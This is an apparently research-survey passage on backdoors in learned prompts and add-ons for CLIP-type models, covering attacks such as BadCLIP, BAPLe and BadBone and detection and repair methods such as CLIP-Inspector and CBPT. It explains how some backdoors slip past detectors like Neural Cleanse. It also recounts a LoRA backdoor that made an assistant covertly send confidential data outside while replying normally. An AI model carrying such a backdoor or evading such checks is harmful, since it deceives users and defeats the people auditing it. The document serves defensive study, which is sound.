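The comparison covers one of the nine combinations of dataset and prompt type. Zhai and colleagues give detailed results for the other eight in an appendix, but none for the patch on an unpoisoned prompt. The attack's success rate on UCF101 with text prompts was 99.98%, but the results don't show how much of that the patch could have achieved alone.

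### BAPLe leaves it out

Hanif and colleagues do not report attack success for a clean prompt in the BAPLe paper or its appendix, and neither do Khan and colleagues in the follow-up.

The same experiments did not test the plain BadNets patch with a clean prompt, but its average success rate can be estimated. Hanif and colleagues used each of the nine classes in the Kather tissue dataset as the target in turn. With a clean prompt, the model's answer for a patched image does not depend on the target, provided the patch is the same every time. If the count includes images already in the target class, the nine success rates therefore add up to 100% and average 11%. If it excludes them, only wrong answers count as successes, and the average is lower unless the model misclassifies nearly every patched image. With poisoned prompts, the average was 60.1% on PLIP, so the prompts contributed roughly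 50 points or more. On QuiltNet it was 15.1%, so they contributed at most 15 points and perhaps only about 4.

This reasoning doesn't extend to BAPLe's full trigger, because the attacker fits new noise for each target. But the trigger also includes a fixed patch, which succeeded 82.8% of the time on PLIP without noise. Nobody optimised that patch to fool the encoder, so the poisoned prompt probably accounts for most of that success. Adding noise with a limit of 4 raised success only to 86.7%, while a limit of 8 raised it to 99.9%. Noise without the patch reached 93.7%, but no result separates the noise's effect from the prompt's in that case.

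The nearest substitute for a control is DePLe, the repair method that trains a new prompt on clean images.

| Model and dataset | Success, poisoned prompt | Success, DePLe's new prompt | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedCLIP, COVID | 99.6% | 5.1% | 94.5 points |
| PLIP, Kather | 98.2% | 21.2% | 77.0 points |
| BioMedCLIP, COVID | 100.0% | 54.4% | 45.6 points |
| QuiltNet, Kather | 95.5% | 66.6% | 28.9 points |
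| QuiltNet, DigestPath | 82.0% | 66.4% | 15.6 points |

The same attack method gives results similar to attack A on one model and close to attack B on another. The trigger's share may be even larger than these figures show, because DePLe deliberately moves the new prompt away from the poisoned one, and an ordinary clean prompt might leave more of the attack working. Khan and colleagues base DePLe on the premise that the backdoor is in the prompt. That looks right for MedCLIP on COVID, but at best half right for QuiltNet.

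### BadCLIP leaves it out too

The control would take only one pass of the triggered test images through CLIP with a clean CoCoOp add-on, but Bai and colleagues don't report it in the paper or its appendices. Without it, the evidence on whether the backdoor sits in the add-on or in the trigger is indirect, and some of it supports each answer.

The warm-up stage is in effect a search for a targeted universal perturbation, and Bai and colleagues don't say how well the noise works at the end of that stage. The attack's near-perfect transfer from ImageNet to ten other datasets doesn't prove that the generator matters, because X-Transfer's patterns also came from ImageNet and worked on seven other datasets without an add-on. Fine-tuning failed to remove the attack, which may mean that the backdoor is hard to dislodge or that there was little in the add-on to remove.

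Two other results suggest that the add-on contributes a lot to the backdoor. BadCLIP works about as well when the noise changes each colour value by at most 1, a twelfth of X-Transfer's limit. Noise that faint seems unlikely to make a clean encoder choose one class nearly every time, though nobody has published the test. In the version with a fixed prompt, success dropped to 2.21% on unseen classes. If the noise had pushed every image strongly towards the target's name, it should have worked against new classes as well. However, that noise came from a separate training run, so the full attack's noise could behave differently. The split-input experiment doesn't settle the question, because it measured similarity to the target rather than the model's answers.

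BadCLIP probably plants a backdoor in the context generator, but its 99% success rate doesn't measure how much of that success comes from the backdoor rather than the trigger.

*Attack on Prompt*, which studies a data supplier in continual learning, found that the choice of loss determined whether the triggers also worked on clean models. BadCLIP, BAPLe and BadPromptFL all use some form of loss that pushes triggered images towards the target, but none of them includes a comparable check on clean models.

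### What the answer changes for a user

If the backdoor is in the add-on, deleting the add-on removes it. When the user goes back to a hand-written prompt or trains a new one on clean images, the trigger's success rate falls to chance. These steps help little if the attack relies mainly on the trigger, because the trigger exploits a weakness in the encoder, which the user keeps. Inspecting the add-on is also less useful in this case, since it may contain almost no sign of the attack. Trigger inversion, which searches for a pattern that sends all images to one class, is less reliable too, because it can find such patterns for classes without a backdoor.

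The two attacks also differ in who can carry them out. Attack A requires someone who can supply the add-on or influence its training. Anyone who can download the encoder and alter the images can attempt attack B, even against users who have never accepted a file from an unknown source.

Changing the encoder may help, but not reliably. A pattern that Huang, Erfani and colleagues trained on a single encoder reduced the accuracy of nine others by almost half on average. Encoders hardened against faint noise are not a complete defense either, because the team found them more vulnerable to patches and to perturbations with a different kind of size limit.

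There is a case for ignoring the distinction. A hospital that gets wrong diagnoses from its scans suffers the same harm whether the fault is in the prompt or the encoder, and the attack success rate of the whole system measures that harm directly. Even a modest contribution from the add-on can matter, since raising the success rate from 85% to 99% cuts an attacker's failures from 15 in 100 to one. And under attack A, the poisoned add-on and the trigger each do nothing without the other, so it is somewhat artificial to place the backdoor in either.

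This view is right for estimating the damage from a particular attack. But the papers also claim that prompt learning creates a new vulnerability, and the success rate of the whole system can't support that claim unless the same trigger fails on a clean prompt. The difference matters to a hospital deciding whom to trust. If the hospital trained its own prompt to avoid an untrusted supplier, attack B would still send 85% of triggered scans to the attacker's chosen class.

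## CLIP-Inspector: testing and repairing a delivered model

Customers need to know whether an add-on from another company has a backdoor before they use it. *CLIP-Inspector*, which Jindal and colleagues published in April 2026, tests the delivered model by searching for a trigger. STRIP can't check the add-on in advance because it only checks incoming images, and the classifier for poisoned borders needs dozens of examples.

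This kind of search, called trigger inversion, is older than prompt learning. The tester doesn't know the attacker's trigger or target class, so they take each class in turn and look for a pattern that makes the model assign every image to it. This should be about equally hard for all classes in a clean model, but much easier for the target class in a backdoored one, because the attacker has trained a shortcut to it.

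Many older detectors look for a small visible patch, so they are poorly suited to BadCLIP's faint, image-wide noise. Others examine the encoder's output for signs of tampering, but they can't distinguish a poisoned CoCoOp add-on from a clean one because both use the same untouched encoder. Khan and colleagues, who developed the DePLe repair, call for defences that examine the prompt as well as the model's weights.

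### How Neural Cleanse works

The best-known trigger search dates from 2019, when Wang, Yao and colleagues, in *Neural Cleanse*, looked for the smallest patch that would send all images to a given class. They describe a patch by its colours Δ and a mask *m*, which has a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel. At 0 the original pixel stays as it is, and at 1 the patch replaces it. For each class *t*, the search solves

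$$\min_{m,\Delta}\ \mathcal L\big(f((1-m)\,x+m\,\Delta),\,t\big)+\lambda\,\lVert m\rVert_1$$

The first term rewards patches that produce the answer *t*. The second adds up the mask values, so it penalises large patches. The program adjusts λ during the search to keep the patch working on more than 99% of the images.

Neural Cleanse then looks for a class whose patch is unusually small. It measures how far each class's patch size is from the median size, then divides that distance by 1.4826 times the median of all the distances. The result is the class's anomaly index. Neural Cleanse flags a class as suspicious if its index is above 2 and its patch is smaller than the median.

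Suppose the search finds patches of 20, 90, 100, 105 and 110 pixels for five classes. The median is 100, and the distances from it are 80, 10, 0, 5 and 10, with a median of 10. The unit is therefore 14.8, and the first class has an index of 80/14.8, or about 5.4. No other class has an index above 0.7.

In the original tests, all six backdoored models had an index above 3, and their clean counterparts stayed below 2. The triggers were patches covering at most 7% of the image. On traffic signs, the method stopped working once the patch was larger than about 14 by 14 pixels on a 32 by 32 image, because the search then needed about as large a patch for the target class as for the others. It also worked less well when more than eight of the 43 classes had their own backdoor, because the backdoored classes no longer stood out from the rest.

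### Neural Cleanse on learned prompts

BadCLIP passed the test that Bai and colleagues ran, with an anomaly index about as low as clean CLIP's. (Their paper states the rule the wrong way round, with an index below 2 as the warning sign.)

BadVisualPrompt should have been easier to detect because its trigger is a small patch. Huang and colleagues ran Neural Cleanse on five clean and five backdoored CIFAR10 borders for each of their four models. At the usual threshold, it missed many backdoors on the three image-only models and raised many false alarms on CLIP.

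The search results and the index sometimes conflicted. For one backdoored border, the search found the patch in the correct corner, but the index was only 1.82, so the border passed. Another border had an index of 3.73 even though the search had settled on the wrong part of the image. Huang and colleagues saw such conflicts about half the time. A person looking at the recovered patterns might therefore catch some backdoors that the index misses.

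In the largest test, Jindal and colleagues adapted Neural Cleanse to CoCoOp. The adapted method identified the target class in only four of 40 backdoored models, including one of ten BadCLIP models. Across those models and ten clean ones, it also flagged 140 classes that had no backdoor.

One reason is that Neural Cleanse doesn't limit how much a pixel may change. Even in a clean Caltech101 model, it found a pattern that sent 99.64% of images to the class used as the attack target in the other models. If the search can force any class, finding such a pattern isn't evidence of a backdoor. The tester then has to judge by patch size alone, which is a poor way to detect a trigger that covers the whole image.

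Backdoors in a model's own weights can also be difficult to detect. In *BadBone*, Yang and colleagues found Neural Cleanse ineffective against six models with such backdoors.

### Searching for a faint pattern

CLIP-Inspector searches for faint noise over the whole image rather than for a small patch. Jindal and colleagues assume that an independent security firm runs the test and has the complete delivered model, a list of possible target classes and about 1,000 unlabelled images unrelated to those classes. In the experiments, the images came from Open Images, a large public collection.

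1. The firm picks a class *c* and starts with random noise that changes each pixel value by at most 4.
2. It adds the noise to the images and adjusts it in 32 small steps to make the model choose *c*. The model's weights stay fixed.
3. It tests the finished noise on other unrelated images and records the success rate, along with the average loss during the search.
4. It repeats this for every class on the list and checks whether one class stands out.

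Unrelated images work well because BadCLIP's trigger overrides whatever the picture shows. Across ten BadCLIP models, noise found with these images succeeded 95.3% of the time on the true target class, compared with 98.6% for noise found with images from the customer's own task. The customer can therefore have a model checked without sharing private images.

With only 100 unrelated images, the success rate fell to 60%. The drop could come from having fewer different images, from making fewer adjustments, or both. The program goes through the images once in batches of 32, so 100 images allow only about four adjustments, while 1,000 images allow 32. Repeating the same 100 images until the program had made 32 adjustments would separate the two effects.

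### The margin loss

The search needs a loss that measures how close the model is to choosing *c*. CLIP-Inspector uses the lead of *c* over its strongest rival:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{margin}}(\delta)=-\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D}\Big[l_c(x+\delta)-\max_{k\neq c}l_k(x+\delta)\Big],\qquad \lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le 4$$

Here δ is the noise, *D* the set of images and *l<sub>k</sub>* the model's score for class *k*, based on cosine similarity. Because of the minus sign, a larger lead gives a lower loss.

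Jindal and colleagues compared this loss with two alternatives on BadCLIP models for four datasets. The first raises the target class's score regardless of the other classes' scores. The second is cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, which BadCLIP also uses.

| Loss | Success on the true target | Standard deviation | Average success on other classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target score only | 77.66% | 26.96 points | 5.37% |
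| Cross-entropy | 81.45% | 13.48 points | 5.26% |
| Margin | 91.09% | 8.73 points | 4.62% |

Raising only the target class's score is inefficient because the noise also changes the context, which can raise the scores of rival classes too. Jindal and colleagues attribute the margin loss's advantage over cross-entropy to its focus on the strongest rival, which lets the search converge quickly however many classes there are.

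The margin loss may also help because it keeps falling as the target's lead grows, which may make the noise work on images that weren't used to optimize it. With two classes and a temperature of 0.01, cross-entropy is already only 0.007 when the target leads by 0.05 in cosine similarity, so a larger lead barely lowers it. Neither explanation has been tested directly, and the ten-point gain over cross-entropy is a rough estimate because it comes from only four datasets.

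### Deciding whether a class stands out

CLIP-Inspector compares each class with the others in the same model. It converts the success rates and losses into *z*-scores, which give the distance from the average in standard deviations, and combines them:

$$S(c)=z_{\text{success}}(c)-z_{\text{loss}}(c)$$

A backdoored class should have high success and low loss, both of which raise its score. The program then converts the combined scores into *z*-scores again and flags the model if the highest is at least 2.

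On Caltech101, the noise for BadCLIP's target class succeeded 94.74% of the time, and no other class exceeded 28.47%. In the clean Caltech101 model, the same class reached 7.51%, although another class reached 33.90%.

It is unsettled whether BadCLIP's backdoor is in the add-on or in the trigger. The 87-point gap between equally short searches on the backdoored and clean models is good evidence that the poisoned generator matters. If faint noise could easily force this class through the encoder alone, the search should have succeeded on the clean model too. However, BadCLIP's attacker spends far longer optimising the noise, so a longer search on the clean model might do better.

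The default scoring rule can't flag any model with four classes or fewer, however obvious the backdoor. A *z*-score among *n* classes can't exceed √(*n* − 1). This limit is 7 for 50 classes and 3 for ten, but 1.73 for four, which is below the threshold of 2. A hospital that sorts scans into two or three diagnoses would need a different rule, perhaps one based directly on the success rate.

With many classes the rule has the opposite weakness, because the highest score can pass the threshold by chance. If a clean model's 50 scores followed a bell curve, the highest would exceed 2 about two thirds of the time. In one supplementary test, Jindal and colleagues disregard a class if its noise succeeds less than half the time. If they also did this in the main test, that would help explain why they had so few false alarms.

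### Results on 50 models

Jindal and colleagues trained five CoCoOp models on each of ten datasets: one clean model and four with backdoors planted using BadCLIP, Blended (visible noise over the whole image), WaNet (a slight warping) or SIBA (faint noise on about 3% of the pixels). They compared CLIP-Inspector with Neural Cleanse and Pixel Backdoor, a newer method that looks for a trigger that changes as few pixels as possible.

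| Detector | AUROC | Target class found, out of 40 | Classes wrongly flagged | Time to check 50 classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-Inspector | 0.973 | 37 | 3 | Under 1 hour |
| Pixel Backdoor | 0.687 | 24 | 55 | 8 hours |
| Neural Cleanse | 0.495 | 4 | 140 | 6 hours |

AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen backdoored model gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5, so Neural Cleanse did no better than chance. The test has 400 pairs of one backdoored and one clean model, and CLIP-Inspector ranked about 389 of them correctly.

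At the threshold of 2, CLIP-Inspector classified 47 of the 50 models correctly. It wrongly flagged the clean model for aircraft and missed two backdoors, WaNet on textures and BadCLIP on satellite images.

CLIP-Inspector also seems to have reached one correct verdict for the wrong reason, since it flagged 38 of the 40 backdoored models but found the target class in only 37. The counts for each dataset and attack point to the WaNet model for satellite images, where it evidently flagged a class that the attacker hadn't chosen. The trouble on satellite images may be partly due to that dataset having only ten classes. With so few, even a perfect outlier would score only 3, and a little variation among the other classes could bring the score below 2.

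CLIP-Inspector can find a backdoor's target without reproducing the attacker's trigger. It found the target in all ten Blended models, although the Blended trigger is at least ten times stronger than the noise in the search. It also found all ten SIBA targets, including one on ImageNet where the attack succeeded only 19.9% of the time. In a separate test, it detected three backdoors in CLIP's image encoder, with no context generator involved.

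The main experiments all used CoCoOp, so it is unclear how well the method would work on a fixed prompt, a pixel border or an adapter. The method might also raise more false alarms on a model such as BioMedCLIP if small patterns can easily change its answer without a backdoor.

### What a positive result means

CLIP-Inspector caught 38 of 40 backdoored models (95%) and wrongly flagged one of ten clean ones. A customer needs to know how likely a flagged model is to have a backdoor, but that also depends on how common backdoors are among delivered models, which nobody knows.

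Suppose 1% of delivered models are backdoored. Among 10,000 models, 100 have a backdoor and CLIP-Inspector flags 95 of them. It also flags 990 of the 9,900 clean models. The share of flagged models with a backdoor is then

$$\frac{95}{95+990}\approx 9\%$$

About ten out of eleven alarms would be false. If half of the delivered models were backdoored, as might be the case with a supplier already under suspicion, about 90% of alarms would be correct.

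The 10% false-alarm rate comes from a single false alarm among only ten clean models, one model per dataset. A standard 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 0.25% to 44.5%. The next table shows how much this uncertainty matters if 1% of models have a backdoor.

| True false-alarm rate | False alarms among 9,900 clean models | Flagged models that have a backdoor |
|---|---|---|
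| 0.25% | 25 | 79% |
| 10% | 990 | 9% |
| 44.5% | 4,406 | 2% |

Across this range, the share of alarms that are correct varies from most to almost none. Testing a few hundred clean models would narrow the range more than testing more attacks. Many of those models would have to come from different datasets, because the only false alarm was on aircraft, where even the clean model classified just 37% of images from seen classes correctly.

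A pass is more informative. Under the same assumptions, five of the 8,915 models that pass have a backdoor, or about one in 1,800, compared with one in 100 before the test. This estimate holds only if CLIP-Inspector detects real attackers' methods as well as it detected the four in the experiment.

Jindal and colleagues recommend setting the threshold with a small collection of known clean and backdoored models, and having a person review any model the program flags.

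### Repairing the add-on

The noise recovered by the search can also be used to repair the model. The security firm adds the noise for the most suspicious class to labelled images from the customer's task, then trains the add-on to give the correct labels anyway. Wang and colleagues introduced a similar repair in Neural Cleanse, which reduced attack success to 6.7% or less in all six of their models.

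On BadCLIP models, a few training steps cut attack success from 98.48% to 7.61%, while clean accuracy fell only from 81.76% to 81.35%. Jindal and colleagues also tried three simpler kinds of training to see whether the recovered noise was necessary. The table shows attack success after each, averaged over the ten datasets.

| Training images | BadCLIP | Blended | WaNet | SIBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
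| Clean images only | 85.2% | 87.3% | 82.6% | 8.3% |
| Images with random noise | 73.3% | 40.0% | 86.5% | 8.6% |
| Images with noise found for a wrong class | 60.3% | 56.0% | 70.0% | 5.4% |
| Images with noise found for the suspected class | 7.6% | 7.6% | 5.3% | 5.8% |

Any further training removed most of the SIBA backdoor, but removing the other three required noise for the suspected class. Noise for a wrong class was much less effective, so the repair depends on the detector identifying the right target. The repair would probably fail on a case like the satellite model above, where the detector correctly flagged the model but identified the wrong class.

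The repair gives further evidence about where BadCLIP's backdoor sits. Only the add-on changed, while the encoder and the attacker's trigger stayed the same, yet attack success fell by 91 points. This isn't quite the clean-add-on control, because the repaired add-on, unlike an ordinary clean one, has learned to resist similar noise. But it shows that changing the add-on can stop the attack, even though ordinary fine-tuning barely weakened it.

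Detection needs only unlabelled images, but the repair needs labelled ones from the customer's task. As with DePLe, a customer who has enough labelled images could have a new add-on trained instead, which would avoid relying on the detector. The repair is quicker, and it is most useful to a customer who has kept only a few labelled images or can't easily find another provider.

### Where the test could fail

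The search uses a noise limit of 4, the same as BadCLIP's. A real security firm wouldn't know the attacker's limit, so the BadCLIP results may be somewhat optimistic, though the success against Blended suggests that an exact match isn't essential. Raising the limit to be safe could make a real backdoor harder to distinguish, because stronger noise can force clean models to predict more of the classes.

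The choice of classes also favoured the method. For datasets with more than 50 classes, Jindal and colleagues checked a sample of 50 that always included the true target. A firm that doesn't know the target has to check every class. At the reported speed, checking ImageNet's 1,000 classes would take up to 20 hours on one graphics card, which is still practical.

All three wrong verdicts were on datasets where CoCoOp does badly on unseen classes. Jindal and colleagues conclude that the method depends on how well the model separates the classes, and argue that a model with low accuracy wouldn't be worth attacking. That argument is weak for two of the three datasets. Their clean satellite model scored 91.14% on the classes it was trained on, and their texture model scored 75.60%. A customer who needed only those classes could well use either model.

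CLIP-Inspector looks for a single noise pattern that works on every image. Jindal and colleagues haven't tested it on semantic triggers, which are meaningful features of a scene, such as a particular object. It may miss them, since Wang, Mei and colleagues report in *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers* that earlier searches for a fixed pattern fail when the trigger is a change in the image's style.

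When Jindal and colleagues modified BadCLIP to evade this kind of search, CLIP-Inspector still detected most of the backdoors, and the attack became much less reliable.

CLIP-Inspector's most restrictive requirement is access to the weights of both the encoders and the add-on, which it needs to trace how each pixel affects the class scores. A customer who has the add-on as a file can supply these weights, but one who only sends images to a company's server, as in SWARM's scenario, can't run the test.

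## What checking the base model no longer proves

Most people who use someone else's prompt or adapter have paid a company for it, downloaded it, or trained it jointly with others. How they got it determines what they can check.

### What users receive and what they can inspect

| Arrangement | Who supplies what | What the user can inspect | What the user can't see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid adaptation | The customer sends labelled images, and the company returns an add-on | The add-on, the CLIP weights and the model's answers | How the company trained the add-on |
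| Paid adaptation with hosting | The customer sends images, and the company returns answers | The answers | The add-on, the weights and any later changes to them |
| Download | A publisher uploads an add-on that anyone can use | The add-on, the CLIP weights, the answers and the publisher's description | The training process and often the training data |
| Joint training | Participants send prompts to a server, which returns the average | The shared prompt, the CLIP weights and the answers | Other participants' images and individual prompts |

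A customer who pays for adaptation normally has labelled images, because the company needs them for training. The customer can use the same images to train a clean add-on for comparison or to repair a suspect one. Someone who downloads an add-on may have no labelled images. They can still use CLIP-Inspector to search for a trigger, because it works with unrelated pictures, but they can't use its repair method or DePLe.

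Downloaders also depend on what the publisher writes about the file. *LLM03:2025 Supply Chain*, an entry in the nonprofit OWASP's list of security risks for language models, warns that such descriptions don't guarantee where a model came from. An attacker could take over a trusted publisher's account or open one with a similar name.

In joint training, a clean result in one round is weak evidence about later rounds, because a malicious participant can join at any time. Backdoors from joint training also mostly disappear if the malicious participants don't take part regularly, according to a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning by the US standards agency, NIST (2025). They last longer in the parameters the model uses least.

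### Five assumptions about safety

#### Verified base weights make the model safe

A user can check whether anyone has altered the CLIP weights by comparing the file's hash, a short fingerprint of its contents, with the hash of the official release. A match rules out attacks such as BadEncoder, which fine-tune CLIP after its release. It doesn't rule out poisoned pretraining data, because the official weights would then contain the backdoor. The hash also doesn't cover the add-on, so a model with BadCLIP's backdoor would pass.

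Language models have the same problem. Red Hat's *LoRA backdoor threat* (2026) reproduces a demonstration in which a LoRA file made an assistant send confidential research data to an outside address while giving the user a normal-looking reply. The base model was clean and leaked nothing without the file. Red Hat, which sells tools for securing such systems, reports only four test prompts, so the demonstration shows that the attack is possible but not how reliable it is.

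#### An attacker needs a lot of data and computing power

BadCLIP needs only 16 labelled images per class to plant a backdoor, and a customer who pays for adaptation may supply them. Earlier, it was reasonable to think that attacks on trained CLIP encoders needed much more data, since BadEncoder nearly failed with 1,000 extra images. The LoRA file in Red Hat's demonstration took a few hundred training examples and a few minutes on one consumer graphics card.

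For pixel borders the question is still open, because the BadVisualPrompt experiments used full training sets.

#### A small file can't hold a harmful behaviour

BadCLIP's backdoor fits in a CoCoOp add-on of about 140 kilobytes. The add-on can be this small because the frozen encoder already turns pixels into features. The add-on only has to connect the trigger's effect on those features to the target class, and specifying one class out of 1,000 takes about ten bits.

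Size can still affect how well an attack works, as Lelle's tests of poisoned LoRA files at different ranks showed.

#### Good results on clean images are enough

Testing more clean images gives a more precise estimate of clean accuracy, but it doesn't show what happens when the trigger is present. BadCLIP barely lowered average accuracy on seen classes. BAPLe lowered clean accuracy more with MedCLIP on MIMIC. Clean tests can catch an attack like that if the customer has a clean add-on for comparison.

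Red Hat recommends adding tests that try to provoke harmful behaviour, because measuring accuracy on the intended task doesn't test security. Such tests should work better for some triggers than for others. A tester could easily think to try text that looks confidential, which activated the backdoor in Red Hat's demonstration, but would be very unlikely to guess a particular noise pattern.

#### The model tested is the model in use

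SWARM showed that a hosting company can use one prompt during testing and another later. Someone else might also make the switch. Red Hat and OWASP both note that popular software for running language models can load an adapter into a system already in use, though Red Hat says this feature is off by default in the software it tested.

Users who run the model themselves have more control because they can check the hashes of all the files, including the add-on, each time the model starts, and block changes while it is running.

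### BadBone: a backdoor that needs both a prompt and a trigger

*BadBone* (Yang and colleagues, May 2026) reverses the usual roles. The attacker supplies a poisoned backbone, the large pre-trained network, and the customer trains a clean pixel border for it. The attacker wants the backdoor to work only when an image has both the border and the trigger, so that testing with only one of them doesn't reveal it.

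The attacker can't see the customer's border, so they train a substitute on similar images. The attack alternates between two steps:

1. The attacker freezes the backbone and trains a border for the task they expect the customer to have.
2. The attacker freezes this border and fine-tunes the backbone to minimise three losses:

$$\ell=\gamma\,\ell_{trigger}+\beta\,\ell_{clean}+\alpha\,\ell_{pretrain}$$

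The first loss trains the backbone to assign triggered images to the target class. The second preserves accuracy on clean images from the customer's task, and the third preserves accuracy on ImageNet, the backbone's original task. All three have a default weight of 1. Without the second loss, accuracy on the customer's task fell to 10.50%, about chance level. Two rounds on a ResNet18 took about 11.5 hours on one graphics card.

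The trigger is a white square 10 pixels wide in the corner of a 224 by 224 image. The table shows the results for a ResNet50.

| Dataset | Attack success, clean backbone | Attack success, poisoned backbone | Task accuracy, clean backbone | Task accuracy, poisoned backbone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10 | 12.44% | 98.66% | 51.58% | 91.04% |
| SVHN | 22.96% | 99.19% | 57.91% | 93.16% |
| EuroSAT | 10.68% | 96.92% | 75.68% | 95.48% |

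Task accuracy rises so much because the attacker has already fine-tuned the backbone on similar images. A customer comparing several backbones might therefore choose the poisoned one. Its ImageNet accuracy is 72% instead of 76.15%, which a careful customer might notice. Comparing hashes would also show that the weights differ from the official release, though the supplier could say it had tuned the model for the customer's field.

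An untargeted version, designed only to cause wrong answers, made the model misclassify between 92.38% and 97.80% of triggered images across three backbones and three datasets.

#### How much the attacker must know

The backdoor still worked when the customer trained a visual prompt that was a patch in a fixed position instead of a border. Attack success was 97.28% on a ResNet18.

The attacker does need a rough idea of the customer's task. When Yang and colleagues prepared the backbone with photographs of faces and the customer's task was CIFAR10, the attack succeeded 79.26% of the time, but clean accuracy was only 11.50%, too low for any customer to use the model. The paper reports much better results when the attacker used STL10, which has similar classes to CIFAR10. However, the 97.64% success rate it gives for STL10 is identical to the one it gives elsewhere for the standard attack, so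 one of the figures may be a copying error.

*BadBone* didn't test CLIP, though Yang and colleagues expect the method to work on its image encoder. The three backbones they tested have 1,000 outputs, one for each ImageNet class, and the supplier tells the customer which ten to use for the new classes. The attack may work less well if the customer chooses other outputs. CLIP gets its classes from text, so an attacker would instead have to predict the class names and prompt the customer will use.

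#### Whether the backdoor is really dormant

Yang and colleagues tested the backbone alone by putting the trigger on ImageNet images without a border. The ResNet18 classified 0.10% of them as the target class, the same as a clean model and the rate expected by chance with 1,000 classes.

This test is less convincing than it looks because the bare backbone chooses among 1,000 classes, while the customer's version chooses among ten. The trigger could raise the target class's score above those of the other nine without making it the highest of all 1,000. An inspector could check for this by limiting the bare backbone to the same ten outputs.

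The paper also reports that the poisoned ResNet50 misclassifies about 28% of ordinary ImageNet images but only 24.16% of those with the trigger. The trigger shouldn't make the model more accurate, and 24.16% is also the clean model's error rate, so the paper may have reported that result twice.

#### Six defences

Yang and colleagues tested three detectors and three repair methods on CIFAR10.

| Defence | What it does | Result |
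|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | Searches for an unusually small trigger | Passed all six poisoned models, with anomaly indices from 1.03 to 1.45 |
| ABS | Stimulates individual neurons and searches for a trigger | Passed all six |
| MNTD | Compares the model with 400 clean and backdoored examples | Detected both poisoned BiT-M-RN50 models but mostly missed the four ResNets |
| NAD | Fine-tunes the backbone on clean images, using a second copy as a guide | Attack success on the ResNet50 was still 99.10% |
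| CLP | Prunes parts of the network that react strongly to small changes | Stopped the attack, but task accuracy fell from 77.52% to 52.10% |
| D-BR | Tries to make the network unlearn the backdoor | Didn't stop the attack, and task accuracy fell to 13.94% |

According to Yang and colleagues' paper, all three detectors examined the backbone with the border in place, so the backdoor's dormancy without the border can't explain why they missed it. The paper nevertheless gives that explanation for most of these defences' failures, and Help Net Security's *This AI model backdoor attack stays hidden until you customize the model* similarly says that the scans took place before the backdoor was active. Neural Cleanse missed it partly because three of the six models had the untargeted attack, which moves each class to the next one, leaving no single target class for the search to find.

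CLP did better than the paper suggests. Yang and colleagues call it ineffective because accuracy dropped by 25 points, but accuracy started high only because the attacker had fine-tuned the backbone on the task. A clean ResNet18 with a learned border scores 54.10%, only two points more than the customer's model scored after CLP. The test covered only one model, though.

A customer can avoid BadCLIP by training their own prompt and BadBone by using official base weights, but neither precaution stops the other attack. A security test should therefore examine the base model and prompt together.

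### Learned prompts that repair a poisoned encoder

*Neural Antidote* (Kong, Fang and colleagues, 2025) uses learned prompts as a defence. The user has a poisoned CLIP model and 16 clean labelled images per class. The method, CBPT, freezes both encoders and trains separate context vectors for each class, so that triggered images are no longer closest to the attacker's target.

The user doesn't know the trigger, so CBPT creates substitutes:

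1. For each clean image *x*, it finds the wrong class that CLIP considers most likely and treats it as the possible target.
2. It picks a picture *x<sub>pos</sub>* from that class, choosing the one whose vector is farthest away.
3. It searches for noise δ that moves the image's vector away from its original position and towards that picture's vector:

$$\min_{\delta}\ \cos\big(f(x+\delta),f(x)\big)-\cos\big(f(x+\delta),f(x_{pos})\big)$$

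4. It trains the prompts to give the correct label to both the clean and the noisy image.

This works even if CBPT guesses the target wrongly for many images, perhaps because the prompts learn to resist noise towards many different classes.

Kong and colleagues tested CBPT against seven attacks on the ResNet-50 version of CLIP, using ImageNet. The averages for fine-tuning and CleanCLIP are calculated from their results. The last column shows the encoder attack by Liang, Zhu and colleagues, which is also called BadCLIP.

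| Defence | Average clean accuracy | Average attack success | Success of Liang and colleagues' attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.9% | 85.2% | 98.8% |
| Fine-tuning on clean data | 58.4% | 46.8% | 95.7% |
| CleanCLIP | 58.1% | 30.5% | 94.4% |
| CBPT | 58.9% | 0.4% | 0.5% |

CBPT's choice of picture in step 2 affects how well it works. When it used the closest picture instead of the farthest, Liang and colleagues' attack still succeeded 24.7% of the time.

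Clean accuracy stays about the same, although 16 images per class are normally enough for a learned prompt to improve on a hand-written one. Resisting the backdoor seems to cancel much of that gain. In the test against Liang and colleagues' attack, accuracy was about a point higher with one context vector per class instead of four, but the attack's success rate also rose, to 3.4%. The main comparison doesn't include an ordinary learned prompt, which would show how much of the protection comes from the substitute triggers.

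The repair leaves the encoder poisoned, so the backdoor could work again if the user switches to a hand-written prompt or uses the image vectors to search a photo collection. A CLIP model that fails a check of its base weights can therefore still classify safely with the right prompts, and one that passes can be unsafe with the wrong ones.

### Is the threat contrived?

These attacks arguably require an unlikely series of events. A text prompt takes little compute to train, so a customer with a few labelled images has little reason to accept a stranger's prompt. The attacker must then also get an image containing the trigger into the customer's system.

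The first objection is strong for CoOp and CoCoOp. A customer who has the images and the skill to use them should train the prompt themselves. The objection is weaker for pixel borders, which can take hours to train, and for organisations with nobody to do the work. People already routinely download LoRA files for language models from strangers on Hugging Face, a public website for sharing models.

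As for the second objection, many systems classify pictures from outsiders who would benefit from a wrong answer. NIST cites ID.me, which checks people's identities from their faces. In the second half of 2020, ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks with masks, deepfakes and pictures of other people.

Attackers don't always need a backdoor. NIST also describes a study of a commercial detector for phishing websites, in which researchers found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 pages that the detector was unsure about. The attackers used simple tricks such as cropping and blurring rather than optimised noise. If such simple methods work, an attacker has little reason to supply a poisoned add-on first, unless they need one specific answer almost every time.

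The attacker may not need to alter an image file either. NIST mentions a face recognition attack that used ordinary objects, such as sunglasses and earrings, as triggers. The main CLIP studies added their triggers digitally, and faint noise might be lost when an image is printed and photographed. In Red Hat's demonstration, the attacker didn't have to submit anything, because the user's own confidential text activated the backdoor.

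The threat is most realistic when the add-on's supplier gains from a particular answer and can also submit images, or works with someone who can. An example would be a company that trains a filter for banned products and also sells such products.

### Documented cases

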